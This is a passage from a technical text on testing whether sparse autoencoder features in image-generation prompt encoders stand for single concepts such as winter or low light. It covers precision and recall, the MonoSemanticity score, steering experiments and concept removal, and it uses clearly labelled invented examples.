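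The label also depends on how the model receives the examples. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on a model that reads both pictures and text. A model asked to summarise each feature's examples in one step gave a clear summary for 66.4 percent of the features at layer 5. The share was 98.8 percent when one model first described each example and another summarised the descriptions. Both figures count summaries whether or not they were correct.

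A feature's label can be misleading even if it looks convincing on its own. The strongest image examples for one feature led to the label "pug dog", while its strongest text examples led to "umpire".

Olson and colleagues ran their SAE on COCO captions and kept only the features that were active on nouns, adjectives or adverbs, about 10 percent of the total. They then labeled those features based on steered images. Filtering by part of speech removes many features for punctuation and grammar, but it could also remove a good winter feature that is active only on CLIP's end token and padding.

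### Precision and recall at several activation levels

The test needs prompts that express winter and prompts that do not, with the labels fixed before anyone looks at an activation. For each prompt, the experimenter records the candidate's highest activation over all tokens and compares it with a threshold. Let TP be the number of winter prompts above the threshold, FP the number of other prompts above it, and FN the number of winter prompts that are not above it. Then

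precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of activating prompts that express winter, and recall is the share of winter prompts that activate the feature. To meet the reading requirement, a feature needs perfect precision but no particular recall. However, a feature with low recall should have a narrower label, such as "winter in forest scenes".

Testing requires more than one threshold, because raising the threshold often increases precision but never increases recall. Reasonable thresholds are any activation above zero, a fifth of the feature's maximum activation, and half of that maximum. If precision is high only at the highest threshold, the feature may still help detect obvious winter scenes, but its weak activations mean something else.

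Precision also depends on how common winter is in the test set. A feature that is active on 90 percent of winter prompts and 2 percent of others has a precision of 98 percent when the set contains equal numbers of both. If only one prompt in a hundred expresses winter, as might be the case in an ordinary collection, precision falls to 31 percent, because every hundred prompts produce an average of 0.9 true detections and almost 2 false ones. A report of precision should therefore include the rate of false activations, which does not depend on the proportion of winter prompts.

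Testing a candidate feature on the prompts used to find it is misleading, because a dictionary has so many features that some can match by chance. Suppose each feature were active at random on half of all prompts. The probability that a feature was active on all five winter prompts and none of five others would be 1 in 1,024, so a dictionary of 49,152 features would contain about 48 apparently perfect "winter features". Real features are usually active less often, which lowers the number, but the best candidate from a large dictionary will still tend to do worse on new prompts.

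Tian, Tian and Hu measured recall on a large scale in language models. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 text examples for each feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that an automatic test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor examples don't explain these failures, since people judged 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of further real examples.

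About 6 percent of these well-rated features failed to activate on at least half of the texts they seemed to describe. The true share may be higher, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened, leaving 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled. Average recall was lower in larger dictionaries. It was 92 to 94 percent with about 65,000 features and 85 to 87 percent with about a million. One known cause of such missed activations is feature absorption.

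This measure is also easier to score well on than recall for a concept. If a feature is active only on "winter wonderland", the language model will write more sentences about winter wonderlands, and the feature may score 100 percent even though its recall for winter as a whole would be very low. Measuring recall requires test prompts drawn from the concept rather than from the feature's examples.

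### Synonyms, other languages, negation and ambiguous words

Most prompts that express winter contain the word "winter", and most other prompts do not. Results on an ordinary test set therefore don't show whether a feature detects the word or the season. Distinguishing the two requires prompts that express winter without using the word, or that use the word without expressing winter.

Synonyms and descriptions can express winter without using the word, as in "a snowy January morning" or "bare branches and frost at a bus stop". They should include winters without snow, or a feature for snow would pass as a winter feature. The prompts also need careful labeling, because "a January afternoon on a Sydney beach" describes summer.

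Other languages serve the same purpose, though French "hiver" or Finnish "talvi" is a better choice than German, whose word for winter is also "Winter". If the feature doesn't activate, the encoder may not have learned the word, so the experimenter should generate an image from the foreign prompt. A summery image suggests that the prompt representation never contained winter, so the feature's inactivity is not an error.

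Negated prompts test the reverse case, in which the word is present but the season is absent. A feature that is active on "a park in summer, not winter" may detect only the word, but the encoder may also have failed to process the "not". The generated image again helps distinguish these explanations. If it shows snow, the representation probably does contain winter, and the feature correctly detects what is in the vectors even though they misrepresent the prompt.

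CLIP's text encoder represents each token using only that token and the ones before it. A feature's activation on the first word of "winter is over" therefore can't reflect the rest of the phrase, so the experimenter should also check its activation on the last word and the end token.

Ambiguous words need the same care. "Spring" can be a season or a coil, and "light" can refer to illumination, low weight or a pale colour, as in "light blue". With CLIP, the context has to come before the ambiguous word, as in "a meadow in spring" and "a mattress with a broken spring".

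In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind for language models. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the most active SAE feature on the word was the same in both sentences. It should be the same if the meaning is the same, and different otherwise.

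| Language model | Correct overall | Same feature for same meaning | Different feature for different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 94% | 38% |
| Pythia 70M | 51% | 72% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 30% |

Chance is 50 percent for the first column of results. In GPT-2 small, the same feature was strongest for both members of 62 percent of the pairs with different meanings, so the strongest feature mostly depended on the word rather than its meaning. The last column has to be read alongside the other two, because an SAE that activated features at random would score almost 100 percent there without distinguishing any meanings.

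Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. Features separated meanings better from about the sixth of its twelve layers onwards, which suggests testing later layers of a prompt encoder as well. TopK, which most SAEs for prompts use, did worse than ReLU, the older rule that sets negative values to zero. At layer 4, the combined score for precision and recall was 0.76 with ReLU and between 0.62 and 0.65 with TopK. But these versions of TopK kept 96 to 384 features active, compared with 32 or 64 in the SAEs for CLIP, so the result may not apply to the CLIP SAEs.

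The test uses only the most active feature, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge may reflect something other than the word's meaning. A less active feature could separate the two senses of "space" perfectly. The figures therefore leave open whether features for single meanings exist, but they are a good reason to distrust a candidate tested only on the usual meaning of its word. Minegishi and colleagues suggest a similar test with ambiguous prompts for text-to-image models. An experimenter testing a candidate season feature can track that feature itself instead of the most active one.

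### A worked example: the word "winter" or the season

The numbers in this example are invented. Feature A ranked first in a search for "winter", and its maximum activation is about 10. The experimenter tests it on 600 new prompts, in six groups of 100, and counts the prompts in each group for which the feature's highest activation exceeds a threshold.

| Group | Example | Above 0 | Above 2 | Above 5 |
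|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Winter", meaning the season | a tree with a bench in winter | 98 | 95 | 70 |
| Winter in other English words | a snowy January morning in Vermont | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Winter in French or Spanish | un banc sous un arbre en hiver | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Another season | a tree with a bench in autumn | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| No season | a bowl of oranges on a table | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| "Winter" without the season | on a July beach, a portrait of Mr Winter | 94 | 85 | 45 |

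The full test uses all six groups of prompts. A simpler test would use only the first, fourth and fifth, which come to mind most easily.

| Threshold | Simple test: precision | Simple test: recall | Full test: precision | Full test: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 98% | 59% | 63% |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 58% | 42% |
| 5 | 100% | 70% | 62% | 24% |

In the simple test at threshold 2, feature A seems to detect winter very well. In the full test, its precision is 58 percent and its recall is 42 percent. Raising the threshold hardly helps, because "Mr Winter" also produces high activations. An ordinary collection contains few such prompts, so almost all of the feature's strongest examples there would have been about winter.

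Suppose the search also produced feature B, which at threshold 2 is active on 93, 88, 60, 5, 2 and 12 prompts in the six groups. In the simple test, its precision and recall are both 93 percent, slightly worse than those of feature A, so the experimenter would have wrongly picked A. In the full test, B has a precision of 93 percent and a recall of 80 percent. Sorting the English prompts by word and season shows the difference most clearly.

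| Prompt contains | Feature A active | Feature B active |
|---|---|---|
| the word and the season | 95% | 93% |
| the season without the word | 20% | 88% |
| the word without the season | 85% | 12% |
| neither | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Adding the word raises feature A's activation rate by 75 points when the season is present (from 20 to 95 percent) and by 82.5 points when it is absent, an average of 79. Adding the season raises it by only 14 points on average. For feature B, the word adds 7 points and the season adds 83. Feature B therefore comes close to detecting a concept, while feature A detects a word. With 100 prompts in a group, a rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, too small to change this conclusion.

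Feature B still does not meet the reading requirement at this threshold because it is active on 19 prompts that do not express winter. The experimenter should read those 19 prompts. If most of the 12 in the last group are negations, the encoder may be at fault. If they are all surnames, the feature still depends partly on the word.

### The MonoSemanticity score and its blind spot

Testing every feature this way would take too long, so researchers have looked for a score that can be computed without choosing a concept first. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed the MonoSemanticity score for features of image encoders. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another.

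The calculation starts with N images and a feature's activation aₙ on each of them. It rescales the activations to run from 0 to 1, and a separate image encoder supplies an embedding eₙ for each image:

ãₙ = (aₙ − min a) / (max a − min a)

rₙₘ = ãₙ ãₘ

sₙₘ = cosine similarity of eₙ and eₘ

MS = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σₙ Σₘ≠ₙ rₙₘ sₙₘ

The weight r is large only if both images activate the feature strongly. This is the formula as printed, but Pach and colleagues describe the score as an average weighted by activation, and such an average divides by the sum of the weights:

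MS = (Σₙ Σₘ≠ₙ rₙₘ sₙₘ) / (Σₙ Σₘ≠ₙ rₙₘ)

The published scores fit only the weighted average. Some features score 1.00, which the printed formula can't produce because rescaling sets at least one activation to zero. It would also give a score of almost zero to a feature that is active on a few images out of thousands, however similar those images were.

The same calculation works for prompts if a text encoder embeds them. In another invented example, a winter feature has activations of 10, 8, 5 and 0 on four prompts, which are scaled to 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The three active prompts describe a bench under a bare tree, a wolf in deep snow, and an old woman at a frosted window. A second feature has the same activations, but its three active prompts are nearly identical descriptions of a sepia railway station. For both features, pairs that include the inactive prompt have a weight of zero.

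| Pair | Weight | Similarity, winter feature | Similarity, station feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

For the winter feature, the weighted similarities add up to 0.55 and the weights to 1.70, so the score is 0.32. The station feature scores 0.95. The printed formula gives 0.09 for the winter feature and 0.27 for the station feature. The winter feature scores lower both ways, even though it responds to something that three very different scenes have in common, while the station feature may respond only to a particular phrase. Season, lighting and style can apply to almost any subject, so good features for them will tend to score low.

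Results from Pach and colleagues are consistent with this concern. They used photographs of plants and animals to train a type of SAE that learns broad features in a small first group and more specialised ones in later groups. The three features in the first group had an average score of 0.06, and those in the last group averaged 0.24. A feature for a whole branch of the tree of life can be as monosemantic as one for a single family, but the pictures that activate it look less alike.

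Pach and colleagues also compared the score with human judgement. In 1,000 comparisons of two features, people saw the 16 images that activated each one most strongly and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They agreed with the score in 79 percent of cases overall, but in only about 56 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. Because people were asked about similarity, their agreement shows that the score measures similarity well, but not whether similarity is the right measure for a concept like winter.

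Pach and colleagues left adapting the score to text for future work, and Liao and colleagues have since applied it to both images and text. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In a standard TopK SAE at layer 15, the features that had both image and text examples scored 0.869 on text and 0.492 on images. Liao and colleagues conclude that single concepts are harder to learn from images.

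The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that features of prompts are cleaner than features of pictures. The text vectors came from the inner layers of a model that writes answers, not from a text encoder that guides an image network. The scores also use only each feature's ten strongest examples for each kind of input, and only the active parts of those examples are embedded. A feature that detects a single word would score very well under these conditions, since its examples would all be the same word.

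The two numbers may not be on the same scale. Pach and colleagues found that the raw neurons of CLIP's image encoder scored about 0.01 with embeddings from one image encoder and about 0.48 with embeddings from another. Without a score for random pairs of text fragments, we can't tell how far 0.869 is above chance. When a language model compared its summaries of each feature's images and texts, it rated them consistent for only 32 percent of these features at layer 15.

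## Changing one feature and measuring the image

A feature can respond to the right inputs and still have little influence on what a model produces. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example from a language model, using 39 features that a scoring method had selected and ranked for a task. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish". Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large.

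Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the interpretability and steerability of all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP's image encoder. They labelled each feature from the pictures that activate it, then set it to a fixed value while a second model described a blank white picture in one word. The feature labelled "dishwasher" produced the word "dishwasher", but the one labelled "rubble" produced "shadow". Of the features that scored above average for interpretability, 49 percent also scored above average for steering, compared with 41 percent of the other features. A clear meaning was therefore only a weak sign of a matching effect.

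Neither SAE worked on prompt vectors, but the same gap can arise there, so the writing requirement needs its own test.

### Setting up the test

The experimenter generates a picture from a prompt, then generates it again with one feature raised. Let d be the feature's direction and a the highest activation it reached on ordinary prompts. Each token vector x becomes

x′ = x + s·a·d

where s is the strength. At s = 1, the edit adds as much of the feature to a token as its strongest natural example contains, and at s = 2 it goes beyond anything in the data. Like Kim and Ghadiyaram's edits, this one leaves in place the part of the vector that the SAE missed. The experimenter also has to fix which tokens to edit. A feature that is normally active on one or two words has a much larger total effect if the edit adds it to all 77 vectors.

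The prompt, the random seed (the number that determines the starting noise) and all other settings stay the same. A run at s = 0 should reproduce the original picture exactly. If it doesn't, something besides the feature differs between the runs.

One setting can change the meaning of s. At each step, Stable Diffusion makes one noise prediction with the prompt, n₊, and another with an empty or negative prompt, n₋, and combines them as

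n = n₋ + g(n₊ − n₋)

The guidance scale g is often 7.5, so a small shift Δ in the first prediction becomes 7.5Δ in the result. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) edits only the prompt's side, while Olson and colleagues also push the negative side away from the feature. If that moves n₋ by −Δ, the combined shift is (2g − 1)Δ, or 14Δ, nearly twice as large at the same nominal strength.

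The choice of prompts also matters. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for single features of the image network, with 100 target attributes in ten contexts each. Some prompts leave the attribute open, and others specify a competing one. For a "low light" feature, "a kitchen with a wooden table" would be an open prompt and "a kitchen in bright midday sun" a conflicting one. If the prompt already specifies low light, the experimenter can run the opposite test by lowering the feature. Baker (2026) argues in *ESSI* that features should be judged on both insertion and removal, since earlier studies of image networks often scored only one.

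### What to measure

Before generating any pictures, the experimenter needs to choose a score for the target attribute and a list of off-target attributes. If the target is low light, its definition might include darker tones, deeper shadows and muted colours. A changed subject, a new lamp or a switch to black and white would then count as off-target.

CLIP similarity is the most common target score. CLIP turns the picture and a description into one vector each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. It takes little compute and works with any description, but it reduces the whole picture to a single number. Shivam and colleagues caution that such scores respond to backgrounds and other attributes as well as the one being tested. Because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, adding a candle to the picture may raise its score for low light if that encoder mixes the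 two concepts.

A visual question answering (VQA) score comes from a model that answers questions about pictures. For example, the experimenter asks "Is this scene dimly lit?" and records the probability of "yes". This score is the best fit for a fixed list of off-target attributes, because each can have its own question. However, it can't reveal a change that nobody asked about, and it may depend on how the question is worded. Once the probability is close to 1, it also no longer distinguishes a dim room from a nearly black one.

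LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. It passes both through an image-recognition network and compares the network's inner activations at matching locations, with weights fitted to human judgements. Identical pictures score 0. LPIPS can detect changes missing from the list, but it doesn't identify them, and it also counts the intended change. For objects, Xu and colleagues exclude the intended change by measuring LPIPS only outside the target's outline. This doesn't work for low light or winter, which have no outline.

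For lighting, it is more useful to compare the feature edit with adding "in low light" to the prompt. If both darken the image equally but the feature edit has a lower LPIPS distance from the original, it has changed the rest of the image less. The darkness has to match because a weaker edit will almost always preserve more of the original.

Some studies combine target and off-target changes into one score. Baker uses the Editing Precision Ratio:

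EPR = |change in the target's score| / average |change in the other scores|

The scores come from a classifier for 20 kinds of object, so the denominator averages the changes in the other 19 scores. Because the formula ignores signs, an edit that removes the target can score as high as one that adds it. The average can also hide a single large side effect. If one of the 19 scores changes by 19 points and the others don't change, the denominator is the same as if each had changed by one point.

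Shivam and colleagues subtract collateral damage from successful erasure, which causes a different problem. A result of zero can mean that the edit did nothing or that it did as much harm as good. Reporting erasure and damage separately avoids both problems.

Measures can also leave out some of the pictures that changed most. When Shivam and colleagues removed a celebrity's identity, their face detector found no face in 20.8 percent of the edited pictures of that person, compared with 3.4 percent of the edited pictures of related people. An average over detected faces excludes the pictures where no face was found.

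### An invented result for a "low light" feature

All numbers in this example are invented. The experimenter uses 40 prompts for daylight scenes, half indoors and half outdoors, with five seeds each, which gives 200 pictures at each strength to compare with the originals. Each percentage is the share of pictures for which a VQA model outputs "yes".

| Strength | Dimly lit | Subject present | Lamp or candle | Black and white | LPIPS |
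|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 97% | 4% | 2% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 21% | 97% | 5% | 2% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 96% | 9% | 3% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 84% | 94% | 31% | 4% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 46% | 19% | 0.61 |

Up to a strength of 0.5, the feature comes close to meeting the writing requirement. The share of dim pictures rises by 52 percentage points, while the share with a lamp or candle rises by only 5. Between 0.5 and 1, the gains are 26 and 22 points, so the feature adds lamps almost as often as low light. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 darkens hardly any more scenes, but the subject disappears from nearly a quarter of the pictures. The feature would therefore seem clean if tested only at s = 0.5 and useless if tested only at s = 2.

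LPIPS rises steadily, so it doesn't show the value of s at which lamps first appear. The darkening alone might produce the LPIPS of 0.24 at s = 0.5.

Averages over prompts can also hide differences between kinds of scenes. Suppose lamps appear at s = 1 in 56 percent of the indoor scenes and 6 percent of the outdoor ones, which gives the average of 31 percent. The feature's direction may include lamps, or the image network may have learned that dark rooms usually contain lamps. If adding "in low light" to the indoor prompts produces lamps just as often, the association isn't specific to this feature, and a better SAE might not remove it.

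The five seeds for a prompt are not independent tests, so the margin of error for the 58 percent at s = 0.5 depends on how often they agree. It would be about 7 points if all 200 pictures were independent, and about 15 points if the seeds for each prompt always agreed. Adding prompts therefore usually reduces the margin of error more than adding seeds. A single seed is still too few, because one starting noise may favour a dark composition.

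### How strength can mislead

Published sweeps show a similar pattern. In an example from Xu and colleagues, doubling the strength of a red-dress feature from 0.15 to 0.30 made the dress no redder but nearly doubled the change outside it. Baker used small sets of image-network features to insert objects and tried three rules for choosing the strength. With identical features, the Editing Precision Ratio was 1.57, 1.99 or 2.64, depending on the rule.

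Researchers can report the result at every strength instead of choosing one. For each case, Xu and colleagues instead take the strength with the largest target gain and measure the outside change on the same picture. This choice favours the feature, because if five strengths of a useless feature gave independent random scores around zero, the best would average 1.16 standard deviations above zero. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting results on another would remove this advantage.

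### Olson and colleagues' single-feature edits

Olson and colleagues raised single features of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and checked whether the images changed consistently. They did this only for the roughly 10 percent of features that had passed their part-of-speech filter, so their results don't cover the rest.

To label a feature, they generated pictures with and without steering, from prompts written for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Using four sample images, they asked the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL for keywords that distinguished the steered pictures from the originals. A random sample of the resulting labels included "bird", "desert", "neon", "blonde hair", "elderly" and "creative expression". In examples made from other prompts, steering the features labelled "sunglasses" and "anime" added sunglasses and an anime style.

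These labels describe how a feature changes the image, which is what the writing requirement concerns. But the procedure doesn't check the labels against the captions that activate the feature, so a feature labelled "neon" could activate on words about cities.

The choice of keyword also hides side effects. Olson and colleagues selected each feature's main keyword by inverse document frequency, which favours words listed for few features. If steering made almost every picture more colourful, "colourful" would be listed for most features and so would rank low. The main keyword would still be "neon", which leaves out the added colour.

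They then tested the labels with CLIP on 100 pairs of a prompt and an attribute:

| Picture | Text | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| original | original prompt | 0.264 |
| steered | original prompt | 0.216 |
| steered | original prompt plus the label | 0.228 |

Adding the label raised the steered pictures' similarity by 0.012 (paired t-test, p < 0.0001). This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Together, the increase and the example pictures are reasonable evidence that some individual features of a prompt encoder have recognisable effects.

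The table doesn't include a score for the original picture with the label added to its prompt. CLIP might score that picture higher with the longer text, especially since Midjourney prompts often already specify striking styles. If the original picture scored 0.276 with the longer text, the extra word alone would account for the whole gain of 0.012.

There was no wrong-label control either, such as comparing an "elderly" picture with a prompt that ends in "neon" to test whether the correct label fits better than any other. Olson and colleagues compared SAE features with random vectors, but only for an image encoder, not for steering.

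The largest change in the table is the 0.048 loss of similarity to the original prompt, which is four times the gain from the label. Part of this loss could be harmless, since a picture with a new attribute may match the old description less closely. The rest could come from a missing subject or a damaged picture. CLIP similarity can't separate these causes, and the experiment has no other measure of off-target change.

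Some of the labels are also too vague to test. "Creative expression" fits nearly anything a Midjourney prompt produces, and "spiritual symbolism", another label from the examples, isn't much stricter. A person can check for a bird or sunglasses, and most pictures contain neither. A success with a vague label is therefore weak evidence that the feature stands for a single concept. A fairer count would leave out labels that people also apply to many unsteered pictures.

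### Removing a concept with one feature

He, Weng and colleagues (2025) report stronger results for a single prompt feature in *A Single Neuron Works*. They trained an SAE with 3,072 features on the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, then used 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman", to look for a nudity feature. They kept features that were active on the first kind of prompt and never on the second, and ranked these by how often and how strongly they were active. During image generation, they subtracted the top feature's direction from the prompt representation.

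In images generated from I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts without the edit and 25 when one feature was subtracted. Subtracting the top ten features left 23, and subtracting the top twenty left 17. Subtracting one feature therefore removed 621 of the 629 detections that subtracting twenty removed.

He and colleagues measured side effects on ordinary COCO captions. The CLIP score, here multiplied by 100, fell from 31.34 to 30.97, so the edit does little harm to unrelated prompts. The edit could still change the pose, the face or the room when it removes nudity. To check this, they rely on example pictures, in which the rest of the scene looked largely the same.

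Removal is also an easier test to pass than insertion. A model can stop drawing nudity by adding clothes, moving the camera or leaving the person out, and the detector counts all of these as successes. To show that the feature adds nudity to an image, an experimenter would have to amplify it on neutral prompts. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) amplified a set of features for the same concept. Detections rose only 7 percent, from 646 to 691, but the prompts already tended to produce nudity, which left less room for an increase than neutral prompts would.

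Other concepts may not have one dominant feature. When Shivam and colleagues edited the same model to remove Elon Musk, edits with the top five or ten features scored between 0 and 0.028, while edits with 48 features reached 0.375. The ranking may be partly responsible, since a useful feature for Musk could exist but rank below the top ten. The ranking penalises features that are also active on other people, and the researchers tested six penalty strengths. With 20 features, the score was 0.360 under the heaviest penalty and zero under the other five.

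### Newer models

Olson and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion 3.5, although many of their SAE's features for that model had no clear meaning. They chose highly active features and used three of them to steer three pictures: Superman on a statue, a koala in a suit, and a cartoon sticker of a girl. They concluded that steering this model is "technically possible". They did not repeat the CLIP test, so the evidence for this model is a few example pictures.

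El Harzli and colleagues had clearer success with the same model, using the blocks of ten numbers that they had assigned to concepts in advance. They replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected. They warn that this may be an easy case. The experiment also doesn't test a feature that an SAE discovered. *SAEmnesia* uses labels in training too, but ties each concept to a single unit. Researchers then don't have to search for a candidate unit, though they still need to measure the unit's effect on other attributes.

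Shi and colleagues extended their method to Flux, where it reduced nudity detections by 213 and lowered the CLIP score by no more than 0.03. The edit suppresses several features at once, so these results can't show what any one of them does.

The fullest results for single features in newer models come from Xu and colleagues, who edited features inside the image networks of SANA and PixArt models. They averaged their results over 1,000 cases and three seeds. In SANA-Sprint, editing a single feature produced 68 to 88 percent of the target gain from rewriting the prompt, depending on the SAE, with less than half as much change outside the target. The method favored these features in two ways. Xu and colleagues confined each edit to the outlined object, which is impossible with a prompt feature because every location in the picture uses the same prompt vectors. They also used the same image-text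 model, SigLIP 2, to select the features and score the pictures.

Xu and colleagues also compared each feature with an unrestricted direction, calculated from the difference between the original picture's activations and those of a picture that already had the target attribute. Single features from the best SAE achieved 86 percent of that direction's gain in SANA-Sprint, and the average across 15 SAEs was 79 percent. Closing the gap would require stronger edits, better-chosen features or several features used together.

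## Steering with many features at once: the results for season, lighting and style

The best-known pictures of an SAE adding winter or golden hour to a scene come from Kim and Ghadiyaram, whose edits combine many features. SAEdit, by Kamenetsky and colleagues, selects features more narrowly. Both papers describe the SAE as separating concepts, but neither reports the effect of any feature on its own.

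### A whole phrase as the steering direction

Kim and Ghadiyaram do not look for a winter feature. They run the phrase "winter" through the text encoder, pass the resulting vectors through the SAE, and add the output to the vectors of the prompt. If c is the phrase's vector at a given position, z(c) its list of activations and D the dictionary, the steered vector is

x′ = x + λDz(c)

A positive λ adds the concept and a negative λ removes it. The user can type any phrase, so one SAE works for every concept without further training.

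The formula pairs each vector in the phrase with the vector at the same position in the prompt, regardless of meaning. In CLIP, the phrase "winter" has a start token, one word token, and 75 end and padding tokens. If the prompt is "A photo of a tree with a bench", the features of the word "winter" go to the word "A". The words "tree" and "bench" receive features from the phrase's end and padding tokens, which also contain the meaning of "winter". The edit therefore changes every vector in the prompt.

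During training, TopK limits the SAE for SDXL Turbo to 64 active features per token. Kim and Ghadiyaram remove this limit when they steer, so every feature with a positive value contributes, because they think the limit cuts off information that matters for image quality and for removing a concept. They don't report how many features are positive, but if one in ten were, 3,277 of the 32,768 features would act on each token, about 51 times as many as in training.

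In the toy SAE with five features, the vector (2.0, 1.5, 0.1) activates only winter and bench under TopK with k = 2. Without TopK, fog and snow are also active, at 0.10 and 1.28. The decoded sum changes from (2.0, 1.5, 0) to (2.77, 1.5, 1.12), so the fog coordinate is about eleven times its original value, and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.64. An SAE that reconstructs vectors well in training may therefore reconstruct them badly when an experimenter steers with it without TopK.

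Kim and Ghadiyaram's explanation for dropping TopK suggests that even the strongest few dozen features left out something useful. If a single feature stood for winter, it would very probably be among the 64 strongest for the phrase "winter", and a good edit would need little else. This is only a hint, though, because they show no pictures or scores with TopK in place.

### The published pictures

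| Steering phrase | Prompt | Model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter | A photo of a tree with a bench, realistic, 8k | SDXL Turbo | the leaves disappear |
| low light | A photo of a forest, realistic, 8k | SDXL Turbo | the forest darkens |
| foggy; golden hour; sunset | A forest path | SDXL Turbo | a gradual change towards each phrase |
| tree with autumn leaves | A photo of a tree | SDXL Turbo | a gradual change towards the phrase |
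| HDR; black and white; sepia tone; astrophotography | geodesic landscape, with three artists' names | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | a gradual change towards each style |
| minimalist | the same | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | minimalist at λ = 1, maximalist at λ = −1 |
| zoom-in, magnify | the same | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | closer and clearer at λ = 1, further away and blurred at λ = −1 |

The prompts and captions come from the paper and project page by Kim and Ghadiyaram. Each result is a short series of example pictures, and the table uses five prompts in total. No score measures how much winter or low light an edit adds, or what else it changes. According to one caption, "zoom-in, magnify" altered the sharpness of the picture as well as the distance, which is an off-target change, though the caption doesn't label it as one.

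The pictures also don't separate some of the concepts well. Golden hour and sunset were both added to the same forest path, and the pictures could look as they do even if the two phrases activated almost the same features. The phrase "tree with autumn leaves" names the tree as well as the season, so the edit strengthens features for trees, leaves and autumn together.

Kim and Ghadiyaram compare their winter and low-light pictures with those of Concept Sliders, which trains a separate small add-on for each weather condition. Their SAE needs training only once, which is a practical advantage but doesn't show whether the SAE keeps winter in one feature.

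The paper's numbers concern unsafe content. Strengthening the edit from λ = −0.1 to λ = −0.5 cut the share of I2P images with nudity from 2.59 to 0.36 percent. The steering phrase listed nine terms, so this edit also combined the features of several words.

Kim and Ghadiyaram also asked 22 people to compare 50 harmless pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with versions steered away from nudity. Participants preferred the steered version 44.7 percent of the time and the original 44.9 percent. This is good evidence that the edit does not make ordinary pictures look worse. But participants judged how realistic, clear and pleasing the pictures looked, so they could have liked a picture equally well even if the bench in it had changed.

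### From a successful edit to a learned concept

Kim and Ghadiyaram believe that their SAE "internalized these concepts" from the I2P prompts that mention seasons and types of shot. They present the pictures as a sign that SAEs can learn diverse monosemantic concepts. This reasoning depends on the assumptions that an SAE must have learned winter to steer towards it, and that the SAE learned winter as a separate feature.

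Another group's results cast doubt on the first assumption. In *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the same steering formula with an SAE they had trained on 52,000 short texts about 52 facial attributes, such as smiles, hats and hair colours. They could still steer portraits towards Barack Obama and Einstein, who are not among the attributes. Their explanation is that the text encoder has already learned these names, and that each name activates a combination of attribute features close to the right vector.

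Ye and colleagues also steered faces towards "Chinese" and "Indian", but those cases are less clear because some of the training texts contained the word "asian". The evidence for the two celebrities is a set of example pictures. Still, if a mixture of facial features can approximate Einstein, a mixture of other features can presumably approximate winter. CLIP learned what winter looks like before anyone trained an SAE on its representations, and the formula adds that knowledge through the vector c.

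The same group also trained an SAE on photographic styles. Their pictures of forests, lakes and trees change smoothly towards black and white, golden hour, pastel tones and neon lighting while keeping their main content. The group gives no scores for these styles or for the earlier pictures.

### The algebra of the edit

An appendix by Kim and Ghadiyaram works out what the formula adds to a prompt. With b as the SAE's offset, the reconstruction error for the phrase's vector c is

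e = c − Dz(c) − b

Rearranging gives Dz(c) = c − b − e, and substituting this into the steering formula gives

x′ = x + λc − λb − λe

The steered vector always exactly equals the prompt's vector plus the scaled vector of the phrase, minus the scaled offset and the scaled error e. Kim and Ghadiyaram present this as an approximation that holds if every part of the SAE is linear, but it needs no such assumption because e is defined as the remainder. It holds with or without TopK, and would hold for an encoder with random weights.

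They compared the full edit with three simpler ones, which add only c, c without the offset, or c without the error. An invented example shows how these differ. The first coordinate is a component that all prompt vectors share, the second is winter and the third is trees. Let x = (10, 0, 3), c = (10, 2, 0), b = (10, 0, 0) and λ = 0.5. Suppose the SAE reconstructs c as (10, 1.8, 0.2), which makes the error (0, 0.2, −0.2).

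| Edit | Formula | Steered vector |
|---|---|---|
| full edit | x + λc − λb − λe | (10, 0.9, 3.1) |
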